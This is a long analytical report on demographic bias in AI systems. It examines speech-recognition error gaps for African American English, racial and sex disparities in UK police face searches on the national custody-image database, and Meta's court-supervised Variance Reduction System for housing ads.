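To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues looked separately at two parts of a speech recogniser. The acoustic model links sounds to words, and the language model judges which words are likely to follow one another. The researchers couldn't access the companies' own language models, so they tried three public ones, which on average predicted the Black speakers' words better. They then compared error rates on 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. The rates were still about twice as high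 for Black speakers, which pointed to differences in pronunciation and rhythm. The researchers said the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data, but they did not retrain a system to check.

The recordings leave some doubt about what caused the gap in error rates. The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the East, and the interviews in Princeville, North Carolina, which had the highest error rates, were on cassette tape from 2004. Dialect seems to matter more than region or recording medium. Black interviewees in Rochester, New York, used few features of African American English, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to that of white speakers in Sacramento.

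The test on identical phrases also could not detect errors caused by differences in grammar, since both groups used the same grammar. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) examined two features of the dialect in 10,036 utterances. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the word error rate more than shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test". A company that collected more recordings of Black speakers reading standard sentences would miss the grammar problem.

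### Newer systems, other recordings

The most direct way to measure how much the gap has narrowed since 2020 would be to run the 2020 recordings through the same five companies' current products. Most later studies have used different speakers or different systems, so they can show only whether a gap exists.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) uses only speakers from the Pacific Northwest, which rules out regional differences between the groups as the cause of the gap in error rates. Across four services, the average word error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. Google's rates were 26% and 16%, but IBM's were 21% for both groups. IBM did worst on Mexican American speakers, at 35%.

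*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent comparison, tested nine models that anyone can download. It used Fair-Speech, a dataset Meta assembled from 593 paid participants giving the kind of commands people give a smart speaker. All nine models had their highest error rate for Black speakers. The table shows six of the models, with a column for Indian-accented speech from a second dataset.

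| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference (points) | Ratio | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small (OpenAI) | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 | 17.6% |
| Whisper medium | 9.8% | 12.4% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 13.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B (Alibaba) | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 | 7.8% |
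| Granite Speech 8B (IBM) | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 | 12.9% |

Whisper large-v3, the largest Whisper model, is almost equally accurate for Black and white speakers, and the remaining difference may be due to chance. But it does worse than the smallest Whisper model on Indian accents, because it often invents words or repeats a phrase over and over. Of the nine models, the larger Qwen model makes the fewest errors on Black speakers' speech, but still makes three times as many as on white speakers' speech. A buyer who looked only at the ratio of errors between the two groups would choose Whisper large-v3, although it makes more errors than the larger Qwen model for both.

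Recording conditions can also reopen a gap. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise, the larger Qwen model's error rate on Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate on Canadian accents did not rise.

Progress has been just as uneven on accents more generally. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. They compared a standard American or British accent with the minority accent that the systems handled worst. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two datasets, though with just 16 systems from different organisations, the study could have missed some real progress. Metzger and colleagues also found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports took any account of accent diversity.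 This is a plausible reason for slow progress, because a new model can get much worse for some speakers without its developers noticing.

### What happens when the training data change

Comparisons between finished models cannot isolate the effect of data, because the models differ in many other ways. An experiment at Google came closer. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) needed short voice queries in African American English but had few. They trained a classifier to recognise the dialect in longer recordings, then used its output and rough location data to pick likely examples from a large store of untranscribed queries. Further training on these examples reduced the recogniser's accuracy gap between African American and mainstream American English by 38.5%, with no loss of accuracy on the mainstream variety.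 A gap of ten points, for example, would have shrunk to about six.

This is good evidence that missing data was part of the cause and that adding data did not fully solve the problem. Label errors may be one reason. When no person has transcribed a query, the recogniser learns from a machine's transcript, and the machine is likely to make the most mistakes in the dialect it handles worst.

In work on Irish cited by Mojarad and Tang, a recogniser trained on equal shares of the dialects also performed unequally across them. In their own tests, larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with each feature of African American English did not consistently shrink. The underlying model can also contribute to the disparity, since many recognisers first learn from huge amounts of unlabelled speech. *Self-supervised Speech Representations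 Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) reports that this early stage can carry the disparity forward when the speech comes from other settings.

### Who gains from being included

As a remedy, Koenecke and colleagues want companies to collect more African American speech, along with regional and non-native accents, and to publish their progress. Mojarad and Tang cite research on the harm of exclusion, in which recognition errors left Black Americans feeling that the technology was not made for them, so they changed how they spoke.

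Others reject the remedy, especially for faces. The programmer Nabil Hassein argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) that Black people had no reason to help build a tool that makes it easier for the state to watch them. Xiang and colleagues warn that developers who try to fix a disparity may keep going back to the same marginalised groups for more data, a problem they call "hypervisibility". Data collection can also be exploitative. In 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that a Google contractor had sent workers to scan the faces of homeless Black people in Atlanta in exchange for $5 gift cards, and had told some of the workers to hide the purpose.

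Much of this disagreement is about who controls the finished system. A more accurate captioning or dictation tool mostly benefits the person speaking, while a more accurate face search benefits whoever runs it and may leave the person it identifies worse off. Obtaining contributors' consent and paying them fairly addresses concerns about exploitation but not surveillance, because contributors cannot consent for everyone the system will later recognise. Speech recognition can also serve people other than the speaker, since employers can use it to score job interviews.

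Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, has tried to settle who controls voice data by owning it. Howard says it worked with Google to collect 600 hours of African American English from speakers in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and decides who may license them, according to Google's *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*. Researchers at historically Black institutions got access first, and Google may use the data in its own products, according to JBHE's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition*. The project has changed how a company obtains data, but it has not yet been shown to reduce the disparity, because Howard and Google do not appear to have published error rates from before and after the project.

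### Testing for bias with data the law restricts

Bias tests need data on race, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to process data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and Sony relied on consent for FHIBE. But people who choose to join a dataset for pay may differ from the people a system is used on, and a bank or an employer cannot easily ask everyone for consent. Xiang and colleagues note that some developers respond by not checking for bias at all.

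Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act added a narrow exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

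Those safeguards protect the people in the data but make the result harder to verify. An outside auditor cannot receive the records, and once they are deleted, nobody can repeat the measurement on the same people.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems, and to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. Its draft also loosened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but member states pressed for the stricter wording. Parliament approved the package of amendments in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of member states gave final approval the same month.

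A separate bill could loosen the rules on training data. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position that would open more personal data to AI training, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* for the German news site netzpolitik.org. That would make large collections cheaper for developers to assemble, but permission to use data doesn't make it representative or supply information about people's race where nobody has asked for it.

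## Police face searches on the UK's national database

Police face-search software, unlike the gender classifiers in the early audits, compares an unknown face with millions of stored photographs and returns the closest matches. A mistake can make an innocent person a suspect. Tests of the UK's national search tool showed that it wrongly returned candidates far more often for Black or Asian faces than for white ones. Police chiefs raised the match threshold to reduce the disparity, then reversed the change a month later because it produced fewer leads.

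### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people police have detained. Forces across the UK run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer starts with a probe image of someone the police want to identify, such as a still from a security camera or a video doorbell. Software from Cognitec converts the face into a numerical template and compares it with the template of every image in the stored collection, called the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The software returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring images, leaving out any that score below the threshold.

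A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, tells forces to treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, so officers need other grounds before they act.

Testers measure such a one-to-many search with two rates. The true positive identification rate covers searches for people who are in the gallery, and is the share in which the software returns the right person. The other rate covers searches for people who are not in the gallery:

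false positive identification rate = searches that return anyone at all ÷ all searches for people who are not in the gallery

Anyone the software returns in the second kind of search is the wrong person. The mistake usually harms the people on the candidate list, who may have no connection to the crime, rather than the person in the probe image, whom the police still cannot name.

### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

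The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes searches with photographs of 401 volunteers. The Metropolitan Police had recruited them in 2022 from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The volunteers included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 82 white women and 86 white men. The test gallery contained about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own custody-style portrait in the gallery and 3,914 without it.

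With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates for everyone who is not in the gallery. The table shows results at five thresholds, with false positive identification rates in the last four columns.

| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
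| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

If police ran 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80 for white people who are not in the gallery, these rates imply that fewer than one search would return an innocent person. The same number of searches would produce about 40 false leads for Asian people, 55 for Black people and 99 for Black women, but only 4 for Black men. The rate for all Black people therefore combines very different rates for men and women. At 0.70, 1,000 searches would produce 116 false leads for white people and 716 for Black women.

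The difference by race at 0.80 is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact ratios are uncertain. If each volunteer supplied a similar number of photographs, about 1,600 of the searches were for white volunteers. Their 0.04% rate would then represent roughly one false match, and one more would have doubled it. The rate for Black women has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

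The test gallery also differs from the real one, which is about 100 times larger and not balanced by race and sex. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so the false positive rate for a group depends largely on how many of its members are in the gallery. If custody images have the same mix of race and sex as the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, the national database has about six times as many images of Black women as the test gallery, and more than 400 times as many of white men. For probes of equal quality, false positives are therefore probably more common in real use than in the test for every group, and the gap between Black women and white men is probably narrower.

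The mix of people police search for also affects who is wrongly returned as a candidate. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the wrongly returned top candidates when the laboratory gave all six groups equal weight among the probes. When it weighted the probes to match arrests, their share fell to 9%, which was still well above their share of those arrests, about 1%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can matter more than the algorithm's own bias.

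### A higher threshold, for a month

The Home Office had draft findings by March 2024, the minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in a written answer, *Police* (2026). Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and *The Guardian* that draws on internal police documents.

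Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's results in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher match threshold. According to its documents, the change significantly reduced bias by race, age and gender, but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become of limited use, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

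At the 2024 rate of about 21,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have left nearly 9,000 more searches a month without a candidate. The seriousness of that loss depends on how many of the missing candidates were the right person, which the reported figures do not include. If real probes were as clear as the test photographs and the higher threshold was about 0.90, the software would have found 92% of the people who were in the gallery and returned hardly anyone else. On those assumptions, about 15% of all searches would have to be for someone in the gallery for 14% to return a candidate. The other 41% of searches that returned candidates at the old threshold would have returned only innocent people, so the forces would have lost very few correct matches by raising it.

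But real probes are often blurred or badly lit, which lowers the scores of true matches too. A higher threshold may therefore have removed many correct candidates, as the forces' complaint suggests. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* gives some support to the less favourable view of the old setting. It reports that almost 98% of searches in Scotland produced no match or intelligence lead. If searches elsewhere are similar, most candidate lists don't contain the person the police are looking for. To settle the matter, forces would have to record which candidates later evidence confirmed, and compare the two thresholds.

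On the test images, at least, raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the rate at which the software found the right person fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Raising it to 0.90 removed every false positive but created a different disparity, because the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers in the gallery, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. A missed match does little harm to the person in the probe image, though it may leave a victim's case unsolved.

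The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. However, the Home Office has said that, at the operational setting, the algorithm finds a person who is in the gallery in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower, where the disparity is large. It would then be hard to defend the Home Office's description of the algorithm as more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", because those circumstances would include the normal setting.

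Later figures also do not indicate a stricter threshold. CaraComp, a face-comparison vendor, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The article cites the police inspectorate.

### Publication and the regulator

The Home Office received the final report in April 2025 and published an updated version on 4 December 2025, about 21 months after it saw the draft findings. The same day, it opened a consultation on new laws for police face recognition.

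The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. During those months, only the organisations that used the tool were in a position to weigh false matches against leads. Neither the regulator nor the people in the gallery could object, because they did not know about the decision.

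### How old the software was

The laboratory had earlier used the same collection of volunteers' photographs to test an algorithm from another supplier, NEC, for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces. It found no variation between demographic groups in this kind of search, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*. The disparity was therefore not an unavoidable result of the volunteers' faces or photographs.

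Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the national database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, released in 2020. By the time the Home Office published the test, Cognitec was selling version 5.9, which had a newer matching algorithm and a completely new component for finding faces in an image.

NIST, the US standards institute, has independently measured this progress. It began assessing demographic differences in face recognition in late 2019, and reports a false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts. Cognitec's rate was highest for West African women aged 65 and over, for whom it fell from 1.9% with an algorithm from 2018 to 0.5% with one from 2024. These rates are for single pairs of faces, so they are not comparable with the laboratory's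 rates for searches of a whole gallery. The 2024 algorithm also belongs to a different product series, which Cognitec places between the police version and its current one. The drop in errors suggests that an update would have helped, but the laboratory tested only version 5.5, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Facial recognition systems across the industry make fewer errors than they used to, but their error rates still differ between groups. NIST found that false positive rates can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026). Citing work by the Federation of American Scientists, CaraComp also reports that even the best system in March 2025 wrongly matched women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

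The ratio between two groups' error rates can be large even when both rates are very low. For example, if an old system wrongly matched 2% of pairs in one group and 0.1% in another, the ratio would be 20. A new system with rates of 0.358% and 0.001% would have a ratio of 358 but make far fewer mistakes in both groups. For someone in a police gallery, the absolute rate matters more than the ratio because it determines how often innocent people appear on a candidate list. But police galleries are so large that even a tiny error rate per comparison regularly produces false candidates, and the ratio determines which group most of them come from.

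### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from IDEMIA, which it chose in an open competition that considered the accuracy of bidders' software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and almost the same gallery. IDEMIA's scores run on a different scale from Cognitec's. The right person's image scored at least 3,981 whenever it was in the gallery, and no image scored above 3,051 when the right person was absent. Any threshold between those two scores therefore gave perfect results for every group.

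Some differences reappear outside that range, but they are much smaller than Cognitec's. The table compares the two algorithms at thresholds where their overall false positive rates are similar.

| Algorithm and threshold | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| IDEMIA, 2212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
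| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| IDEMIA, 1860 | 10.0% | 7.8% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 15.6% |

In the lower pair of rows, the rate for Black volunteers is about ten times the white rate with Cognitec and one and a half times with IDEMIA. This is strong evidence that changing the algorithm reduces the disparity, because the photographs and the measure stayed the same.

A perfect score on this test does not guarantee perfect results in use. The safe range of thresholds comes from the same photographs that gave the perfect score, which were sharp and mostly well posed. True matches will score lower when the probes are blurred and may fall below the range, while some strangers in a gallery of 19 million images will probably score above it. The sample is also too small to detect rare problems reliably. If one Black woman in 50 had a face that triggered false matches, a test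 with 60 Black women would have a 30% chance of including none of them.

The new algorithm was not yet in routine use in spring 2026. In a written answer on 25 March, Jones said that police would test the new service "in the coming months" and that the results would inform decisions about rolling it out. The government has committed £26 million to the system. In November 2026, inspectors still described an algorithm that wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, which suggests that the old one remained in use at least while they gathered evidence.

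### Does human review protect people?

The Home Office's main defence is that the algorithm doesn't make any decisions. An operator and an investigating officer each examine a possible match, and officers must look for other evidence before they act. The Home Office argues that these safeguards were in place before the test and protect people from the bias it revealed. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance.

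The argument has some force, because the laboratory measured only what the software returns and said that correction by operators was outside its scope. Operators might reject many of the 99 false leads per 1,000 in the example above. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches on the database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained.

But an absence of reports is weak evidence when forces keep poor records. According to CaraComp's account of the inspection, police do not always log their searches, so a person can become a suspect without any record of why. Arrests are also only the most visible harm, and nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match. In a case involving a different system, live street cameras, the Metropolitan Police did not arrest the anti-knife-crime activist Shaun Thompson, but he says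 officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

The reviewers' task is also difficult because the software has picked the faces most like the probe from among millions, so a wrong candidate may well look convincing, especially beside a blurred image. If reviewers rejected the same proportion of false candidates in every group, the remaining ones would be just as unevenly distributed as before. Human review reduces the number of people harmed, but it makes the system fairer only if reviewers catch a larger share of the mistakes in the groups where the software makes more of them. The published tests do not measure whether they do.

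When the Home Office published the results, it asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces, to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. HMICFRS reported in November 2026. It found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of *The Guardian*'s coverage. RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, is the inspectors' term for these searches. Some investigators did too little to corroborate a match, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Operators had also submitted blurred probes and images with several faces.

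These findings contradict the claim that officers always check a match against other evidence, although they do not show that most officers fail to. The inspectors warned of a risk of wrongful arrest, but neither account of their report gives the number of such arrests. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. One case cannot establish a racial pattern, and the number of others cannot be known without reliable logs.

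The ICO's audits of police forces found similar weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied less well with data-protection rules in retrospective searches than in live face recognition. The ICO called for better training, clearer records and checks for accuracy and bias.

HMICFRS also noted that no comprehensive law covers the technology. A week earlier, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government had said it would create one, along with an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. At present, one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council. The Home Office expects to monitor the IDEMIA system in use, but it treats later changes to the settings as operational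 policy for the police. If the new algorithm also returns too few leads from poor images, forces will have the same reason they had in 2024 to ask for a lower threshold.

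## Housing ads on Facebook under a US government settlement

British police chiefs could undo their own correction because no outside body had set a limit on the disparity. By contrast, a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department required Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to keep differences by race and sex in who saw housing ads on its platforms within agreed limits. A federal court was to supervise the company until June 2026.

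### How neutral targeting produces a skewed audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, such as all adults near a city, and a budget. Meta then decides which of those people see the ad, a stage known as delivery. Whenever a space opens in someone's feed, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction, and the one with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

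total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them.

Suppose the software bids $10 per click for a landlord's ad and the quality score has no effect. If the model predicts a 2% chance of a click from one user and 1% from another, the ad is worth 20 cents in the first auction and 10 cents in the second. When the best rival ad is worth 15 cents in both, only the first user sees the landlord's ad. If the predictions differ on average between Black and white users, the audience will be skewed even though the landlord targeted everyone. Rival bids can have the same effect, since an ad will lose more auctions for women if other advertisers pay more to reach them. Meta's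 *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledges that competition and differences in people's interests can both skew delivery even when targeting is neutral.

Researchers separate Meta's effect on who sees an ad from the advertiser's by running paired ads with the same target audience and budget but different content. Any large difference in who sees them must then arise during delivery. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, summarises several such experiments. In one that used job ads, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

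According to Brody, who formerly led the legal team behind a lawsuit against Meta, the company says that people get the ads most relevant to them and that any discrepancies even out at scale. Relevance probably explains some of the skew. But when researchers at the University of Southern California ran the same job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn, they found a significant gender skew only on Facebook. The two sites have different users, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the skew depends partly on how a platform delivers ads.

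In an earlier settlement with civil-rights groups, in 2019, Meta agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code. It also removed those three characteristics from a tool that found new audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers. The auction still determined who saw each ad, and ProPublica and others continued to find skewed delivery. An audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues, cited by Imana and colleagues, found that the modified tool also produced skewed audiences. The tool still matched people by their online behaviour, which can act as a proxy for race or gender.

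### The 2022 settlement and its measure of disparity

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, alleging that both its targeting tools and its delivery algorithms violated the Fair Housing Act. The two sides had already agreed on settlement terms. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to withdraw the modified audience tool for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the department's page on the case.

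"Variance" in the settlement means the gap between two audiences, not the statistical quantity of that name. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people who saw this particular ad. The settlement compares the two through impressions, which are single showings of an ad:

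eligible ratio = the group's share of all ad impressions in the eligible audience over the past 30 days

delivery ratio = the group's share of this ad's impressions

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and men get 0.4 of an ad's impressions and women get 0.6, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have had to shift a tenth of the impressions from women to men. For race, the groups are Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. Meta uses BISG to estimate each user's race from surname and location.

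The baseline gives more weight to people who use Facebook heavily. If an audience contains 100 men who each saw 100 ads last month and 100 women who each saw 150, the eligible ratios are 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women. An ad with 60% of its impressions going to women would then have no variance.

The settlement's limits of 10% and 5% are looser than they may look. If men and women have equal eligible ratios, a variance of 10% allows the 40–60 split above, in which men get two thirds as many impressions as women. A hiring tool with the same disparity, an impact ratio of 0.67, would fail the four-fifths rule. The 10% limit allows even larger relative disparities for small groups. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 0.1, an ad that no Black user sees can have a variance of exactly 10% and comply.

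Meta had to keep a set percentage of housing ads, not all of them, at or below a variance limit. The target for this percentage, called coverage, rose in three stages during 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets in a letter to the court on behalf of both sides.

### How the system changes the bids

The VRS adjusts the auction. Once enough people have seen a housing ad, the system compares the ad's delivery ratios with the eligible ratios. If they differ, it raises or lowers a multiplier on the ad's bid for each new viewer. It repeats this process throughout the campaign. In the landlord's case, the ad was worth 10 cents for the second user and lost to a rival worth 15 cents. With a multiplier of 1.6, it would be worth 16 cents and win.

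Meta trained the VRS on past data through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) states that the VRS never receives an individual's gender or estimated race. It gets only group totals, with random noise added to protect privacy, and a numerical summary of the person about to see an ad. The system can therefore steer an ad towards Black users only by using patterns in that summary that correlate with race. Meta also acknowledges that an ad with few impressions gives the system little chance to find a correction that works, that measurements arrive late, and that improving the balance by gender may worsen the balance by race.

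### What the paid reviewer could check

Meta had to report its coverage to an independent reviewer every four months. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. The reviewer could not be a firm that either side had already paid or consulted in the matter.

The table shows coverage for housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, from Guidehouse's first report and its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

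| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Reported, first period | Final target, December 2023 | Reported, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in the table, and coverage rose between the two periods, but in mid-2024 about one in seven of these ads still had a variance by race above 10%. All the figures come from after the VRS launched, so they do not show how much it reduced the variance.

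Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got exactly the same results, but this mainly checked Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse also created artificial user data to test the methods behind the totals. It found that coverage depended on the minimum estimated probability Meta required to assign someone to a racial group, which was 50%. The calculation also left out some impressions, such as those where the user's sex or location was unknown. Guidehouse judged that none of these problems changed its verdict.

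Guidehouse, the reviewer, could not independently confirm that Meta had counted the impressions correctly. Imana and colleagues point out that it ran no test ads, had no direct access to Meta's internal data and received no cost data. The settlement let Guidehouse request more information, but only what it needed to verify the coverage figures. A court could settle any dispute over those requests. Guidehouse's task did not include measuring how many people saw the ads or what advertisers paid to reach them.

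### An outside test with 36 pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, made the comparison that the official reviews lacked. They ran each of six ads twice, once with the VRS and once without. Advertisers switch the VRS on by declaring that an ad is for housing. Because Meta may reject a housing ad that isn't declared as one, the researchers used ads for other things and falsely labelled one copy of each as housing. The ads were for golf, two universities, an insurance product, a financial product and a hair product likely to skew towards Black women.

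Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers built the audiences to let them infer race from location. They tested each ad on three audiences for race and three for sex, which made 36 pairs.

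The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. The variance by sex was under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without the VRS, so there was much less to correct.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the VRS switched on. This is partly circular, since those ads will tend to lie near their own average. But the ads with the VRS went to similar audiences whatever they advertised, while the racial makeup of the audience for every ad without it was at least ten points from that average. This difference would be hard to explain if the VRS did nothing.

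Labeling an ad as housing may also do more than turn on the VRS, since Meta announced in 2023 that it was removing sensitive inputs from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads. Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, so Imana and colleagues reran the hair-product ad with those labels. The results help to separate the two effects. Black users received 43–44% of impressions with the housing label, 55–60% with the job or credit label, and 60–65% with no label. Removing inputs from the models therefore seems to have done little by itself, and the correction appeared only where the government had set targets. However, this part of the test used a single ad on three audiences, and Meta has not published what coverage it aims for on job and credit ads.

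### Fewer people for the same money

With the VRS on, the average ad reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. These are nearly the same finding, because reaching a tenth fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

Levelling down means reducing a disparity by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. An employer levels down if it passes the four-fifths rule only by selecting fewer people from the favoured group. The settlement allows Meta to do the same with ads because it sets no minimum for total impressions. For the hair-product ad, the researchers compared reach by race and by sex on six audiences. In four of them, the ad reached fewer people in both groups.

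How much a smaller audience matters depends on what the ad offers. A landlord with one flat can house only one household, so showing the ad to fewer people may deprive nobody of a home, but the audience's racial make-up still affects who has a chance. If a lender can serve every suitable applicant, each person who misses the ad may lose an opportunity. No one has followed users from an ad to a tenancy or a mortgage, so it is unknown whether the settlement helped anyone find housing.

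Imana and colleagues also showed that the loss of reach was avoidable. They divided the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of 36 comparisons with the VRS, this reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. Landlords could not split their budgets this way themselves, because Meta bars them from targeting by gender and does not give them users' race. Meta could do it for them, but it would have to assign each user to an estimated racial group, whereas the VRS uses race only in group totals. The researchers present the method as evidence that better designs exist and do not claim it is ready to replace the VRS.

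The size of these effects in ordinary campaigns is uncertain. The VRS took a few hours to start, which is a large part of a one-day campaign, and real housing ads may face different competition than ads for golf or hair products. The two copies of each ad also went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other, and differences between those audiences could explain some of the difference in cost. The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men, which did not change their conclusions.

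### Criticisms of the settlement's terms

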